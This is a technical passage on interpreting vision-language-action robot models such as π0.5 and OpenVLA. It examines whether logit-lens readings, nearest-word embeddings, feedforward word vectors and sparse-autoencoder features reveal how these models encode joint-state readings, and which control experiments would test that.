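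The last prompt token is an exception because the model predicts the first token of its answer there. In π0.5, this position follows the word "Action", so a reading there would reflect the robot's next output rather than a joint.

Gemma was originally trained to predict every next token, and the weights may also retain some of that ability. At the space before a joint's number, the model could therefore be guessing the first digit. A guess of 1 would often be right, since 111 of the 256 bin numbers (43%) start with a 1. A researcher who checks the lens against real joint readings has to account for matches that occur by chance.

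The last VLM layer is the worst place to use the lens in π0.5, although in text models the lens is usually most reliable at the last layer. The action expert attends to vectors that each VLM layer computes from its input, so it never receives the last layer's output. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) excludes that layer for this reason. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that editing the layer's output did not change how the robot's hand moved.

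OpenVLA outputs its actions as vocabulary entries, so the logit lens can return an action bin at the action positions. Jin and colleagues' claim that the lens doesn't transfer to VLAs at all, because actions aren't words, is therefore too broad. The claim does hold for joint readings, because no VLA discussed here learns to output them.

For projected states, the lens can't always be computed. In π0, the state's embedding has 1,024 numbers but the rows of U have 2,048, so the two can't be multiplied. In SmolVLA and π0.7, the state enters the VLM and the multiplication works, but the model was never trained to predict a vocabulary entry at that position.

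The lens can still give useful readings at positions without a prediction target. VLMs aren't trained to predict words at image positions, but Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that the lens increasingly returns words for what an image patch shows in later layers. One possible reason is that the VLM has to name objects in its answers, which is easier if it represents them in a form close to the words. Robot training doesn't require π0.5 to name its joint angles, so there is less reason to expect the same of state tokens.

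*The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) names seven conveniences that interpretability tools for language models rely on, including a single residual stream, one vocabulary matrix, one pass through the network per output and a target token to check against. VLAs lack two to six of these, depending on their design. The tools still run on VLAs, but they give "numerically plausible outputs that no longer mean what they did on an LLM". In π0.5, state tokens have no target token to check against, the action expert has its own residual stream, and each chunk of actions takes ten passes through that expert.

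### When the lens shows 128

Suppose the lens returns 1, 2 and 8 at the three digits of the base joint's value. The prompt contains 128, and the joint is in the middle of its range. The reading could be a copy of the input, or a default that appears for almost any pose, since 128 is the middle bin. The VLM could also have estimated the arm's position from the images and stored the result at these tokens.

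Changing the prompt and the images separately distinguishes these explanations:

| Prompt | Arm in the images | Copy | Default | Estimate from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 175 | 128 | 175 | 128 | 128 |
| 128 | 175 | 128 | 128 | 175 |

The first row can't distinguish between them, so a joint near the middle of its range is a poor choice for a demonstration. The third row requires a simulator that can render the arm in a new pose. Real results may be mixed, with a copy in the early layers and something else in later ones, so the researcher should repeat the test at several layers.

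Even a reading that follows the images perfectly might not affect the robot's movements. A researcher can test this by removing the part of the activation that lies along the ten digit embeddings, which is most of what the lens uses to tell digits apart. The removal should cover every state position and happen before the last VLM layer, with the removal of ten random directions as a comparison. If only the first edit changes how the actions respond to the joint, the policy probably uses the part that the lens shows. If neither edit does, the policy may rely on a part of the activation that the lens doesn't show, or on joint information that has already reached other tokens.

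### The nearest word to an embedding

A simpler method skips the model's final rescaling and finds the vocabulary entry whose embedding is closest in direction to the token's vector. For a digit in π0.5's prompt, this trivially returns the same digit. The method also returns a word for any projected state, whatever the vector encodes, because some entry is always the closest.

The cosine similarity between a state embedding and its closest vocabulary embedding can look better than chance even when the two are unrelated. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02. But PaliGemma has about 257,000 vocabulary entries, and if their embeddings pointed in random directions, the closest one to a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.10. Real embeddings are clustered, so the researcher should measure this baseline with random vectors of the same length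 as the state embedding.

The projection's bias can also determine which word is nearest to a state embedding. The embedding is h = Wq + b, where q is the vector of joint states and b is the bias. If b is much longer than Wq, nearly every pose has the same nearest word, which reflects the bias rather than the pose. Searching for the words nearest to each joint's column of W avoids this problem, though the columns aren't trained to match words either.

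*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu et al., 2021) studied language models' learned prompts, which are vectors that training adjusts directly so that a model performs a task. It found vectors whose nearest words formed almost any chosen text, even the description of a different task. These prompts still performed within 2% of the best ones for the original task. A projected state is also a learned vector that need not resemble a word, so even a sensible nearest word, such as "elbow", would be weak evidence about what the vector does.

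### Feedforward weights that resemble words

Vocabulary readings have done better on the model's weights than there is any reason to expect on state tokens. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied them to the feedforward networks of OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that writes its actions as tokens. The output of a feedforward network is a weighted sum:

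FFN(x) = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are fixed weights, and the input x determines only how much of each the network adds. Multiplying a vector by the vocabulary matrix gives a score for each token. The top-scoring tokens for one vector in π0-FAST include "tough", "strength" and "toughness", and those for one in OpenVLA include "up" and an action token.

Häon and colleagues sampled ten vectors per layer from PaliGemma and from the robot model. They counted a vector as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern, and found similar proportions in both models. Robot training doesn't seem to erase the word structure of these weights. But the criterion is lenient, and some patterns involved only spelling or computer code.

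Researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by choosing groups of vectors with related words and setting their coefficients to a fixed value while the policy ran. In simulation, OpenVLA's hand moved 28% farther on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. The effect ranged from slightly negative to large across settings.

On a real UR5 arm, π0-FAST carried a toy penguin lower when the researchers strengthened six "low" vectors. Strengthening "high" or random vectors made little difference compared with no intervention. In the speed test, "slow" vectors reduced the predicted movements, while "fast" vectors had little effect. The arm carried out only the unedited actions in this test, so the test doesn't show how well the robot would have worked at the slower speed. The training recordings deliberately included low, high, slow and fast movements, though the instructions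 didn't mention them.

The method didn't work reliably when Jin and colleagues tried it on π0.5. They strengthened vectors for "red" or "yellow" and asked the robot to approach some chips, but the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Colours may be harder to steer than speed. The architecture could matter too, since π0-FAST's VLM generates the actions, whereas in π0.5 an edit to the VLM has to reach the action expert through attention.

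None of the directions in these tests relates to joint readings. This is a missed opportunity, because Häon and colleagues' UR5 policy received six joint positions and a gripper position, and openpi's version of π0-FAST writes them as digits in the prompt. A follow-up could look for feedforward vectors that favour digits and test whether their coefficients at a state token change with the joint's position.

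The words alone wouldn't show what such a vector does. For example, the first four tokens for one of the six "low" vectors on the UR5 are "low", "high", "low" and "high", ignoring differences in spacing. That vector could represent height in general, and only its effect on the robot can show which way it pushes. A vector that favours several digits would also be ambiguous, since it could represent a large value, a small one, or just the fact that the token is a number.

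### Text features inside a robot model

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for directions in the activations themselves. An SAE approximates each activation as

h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where c is a constant vector, the directions d₁, d₂ and so on are the same for every input, and only a few of the strengths z₁, z₂ and so on are above zero at a time. Each direction is called a feature. In language models, researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest.

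Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, tried this with an SAE that other researchers had trained on Llama 3. They inserted it at layer 25 of a robot policy modelled on Magma, which is also built on Llama 3. They then averaged the differences in feature strengths between paired simulated scenes, where the gripper should open in one and close in the other. Adding this average at the final action token made the gripper stay open more of the time in a task with a toy carrot and a plate.

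The result suggests that directions learned from text remain usable after robot training, but it is weaker evidence that they keep their meanings. Khan and colleagues found the features by comparing robot scenes and give no text label for the most important one, feature 4909. Many other features changed along with it. Their method also replaces the activation with the SAE's approximation, and they report no comparison with a random direction or with the approximation alone. The gripper's opening is part of the robot's state, but they edited an action token, so the result provides little evidence about how the policy processes sensor readings.

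Text labels could mislead at state tokens. In the UR5e prompt, the third joint, the elbow, has the number 199. A feature that responds most strongly to years in the 1990s, or to prices like $1.99, might also respond to these digits. An automatic labelling tool would then describe the elbow's angle as a "year" or "price".

A researcher can check such a label by turning the joint by one bin, from 199 to 200. A feature for the joint's position should hardly change, while a feature for the 1990s should drop sharply. The researcher can also move 199 to a different joint in the prompt, since a feature tied to the written number will move with it. Even if these tests support the label "1990s", the feature could still affect the robot's actions if training has reused it to recognise that bin. The label would then correctly describe the text the feature came from but misdescribe what the feature does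 in the policy.

Researchers would also need new SAEs for π0.5. Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, covers Gemma 2, but the PaliGemma model in π0.5 is built on the first Gemma, and SAE directions from one network don't carry over to another.

### Features learned from robot activations

Training an SAE on a robot model avoids inherited text labels, but researchers need another way to find out what each feature means. Swann and colleagues compared features of π0.5 and OpenVLA with video of the robot and could interpret 95 of the 120 they sampled, but most of these were specific to a few recordings. An automatic classifier marked 97% of π0.5's features as memorised after training on LIBERO, and 89% after training on DROID, a more varied collection of real robot recordings. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) used four of Swann and colleagues' activation statistics to compare other robot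 models.

The classifier can miss general features, such as feature 1939. This feature is active in 73% of LIBERO episodes, but only within the first 20 time steps, and Swann and colleagues think it represents the robot's home position. Another feature, from the DROID model, is about twice as strong when the robot pinches thin objects as when it uses wider grasps, which is consistent with the feature tracking how wide the gripper is open.

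These two features are the closest to state features in the published SAE results, but both could be responding to the camera images. The home-position feature could be responding to a scene in which nothing has moved yet. Editing only the joint numbers would show whether either feature depends on them, provided the checkpoint receives them.

The main SAEs in this study were also poorly suited to finding state features in text. Swann and colleagues trained them on each VLM layer's activations averaged over all tokens, including 768 image tokens. An eight-number state written as digits takes about 29 tokens, which would be less than 4% of the average once the image tokens and roughly 20 instruction tokens are included. They also trained SAEs on individual text tokens, but report only about 21 of these per time step. That is too few for an instruction and a typical eight-number state, so these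 SAEs probably covered little or none of the state text. Their features were also harder to interpret, and the general ones often responded most to words like "the" and "and".

Jin and colleagues kept the tokens separate and used the robot's movements to choose features. Their software marked the turning points in the hand's path, grouped similar moments, and scored each feature by how sharply it changed around those moments. The researchers then set one feature at a time to zero. This method can find features that matter for a grasp, but it would easily overlook one that follows the elbow throughout the task.

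| SAE study | What the SAE learned from | How researchers chose or labelled features |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Text | Scenes that differ in the gripper action |
| Swann and colleagues | Robot recordings, mostly averaged over tokens | Activation statistics and video |
| Jin and colleagues | Robot runs, with tokens kept separate | Turning points in the hand's path |

Removing a single feature from π0.5's VLM barely changed average success, which stayed between 94% and 97% for every layer and selection method, compared with about 97% without the edit. But when Jin and colleagues removed 16 random features at once from the first layer, success on one set of tasks fell from 98% to 8%. A state feature in the VLM could therefore look unimportant when removed alone because other features carry similar information. In the action expert, removing one highly ranked feature usually stopped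 the robot from succeeding at all, which makes it just as hard to tell what that feature did.

Measures of an SAE's quality can also be misleadingly good. At OpenVLA's layer 16, Jin and colleagues' SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but replacing the activations with its output reduced the success rate from 68% to zero. Grant and colleagues found something similar in π0.5's action expert with SAEs that averaged over the 50 action tokens. These explained more than 95% of the variance, but using their output cut the success rate from 90% to 3%. An SAE for joint readings should therefore pass a test on the robot that includes states where a small change in a joint calls for a different action.

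Features can also depend on the SAE's random starting point. Swann and colleagues trained seven SAEs on the same π0.5 activations and each time recovered similar top features for one episode. Jin and colleagues instead matched features by their directions and found that at most two of the top five agreed between any two SAEs. A researcher who finds an "elbow feature" should check that it reappears in a second SAE before treating it as part of the policy.
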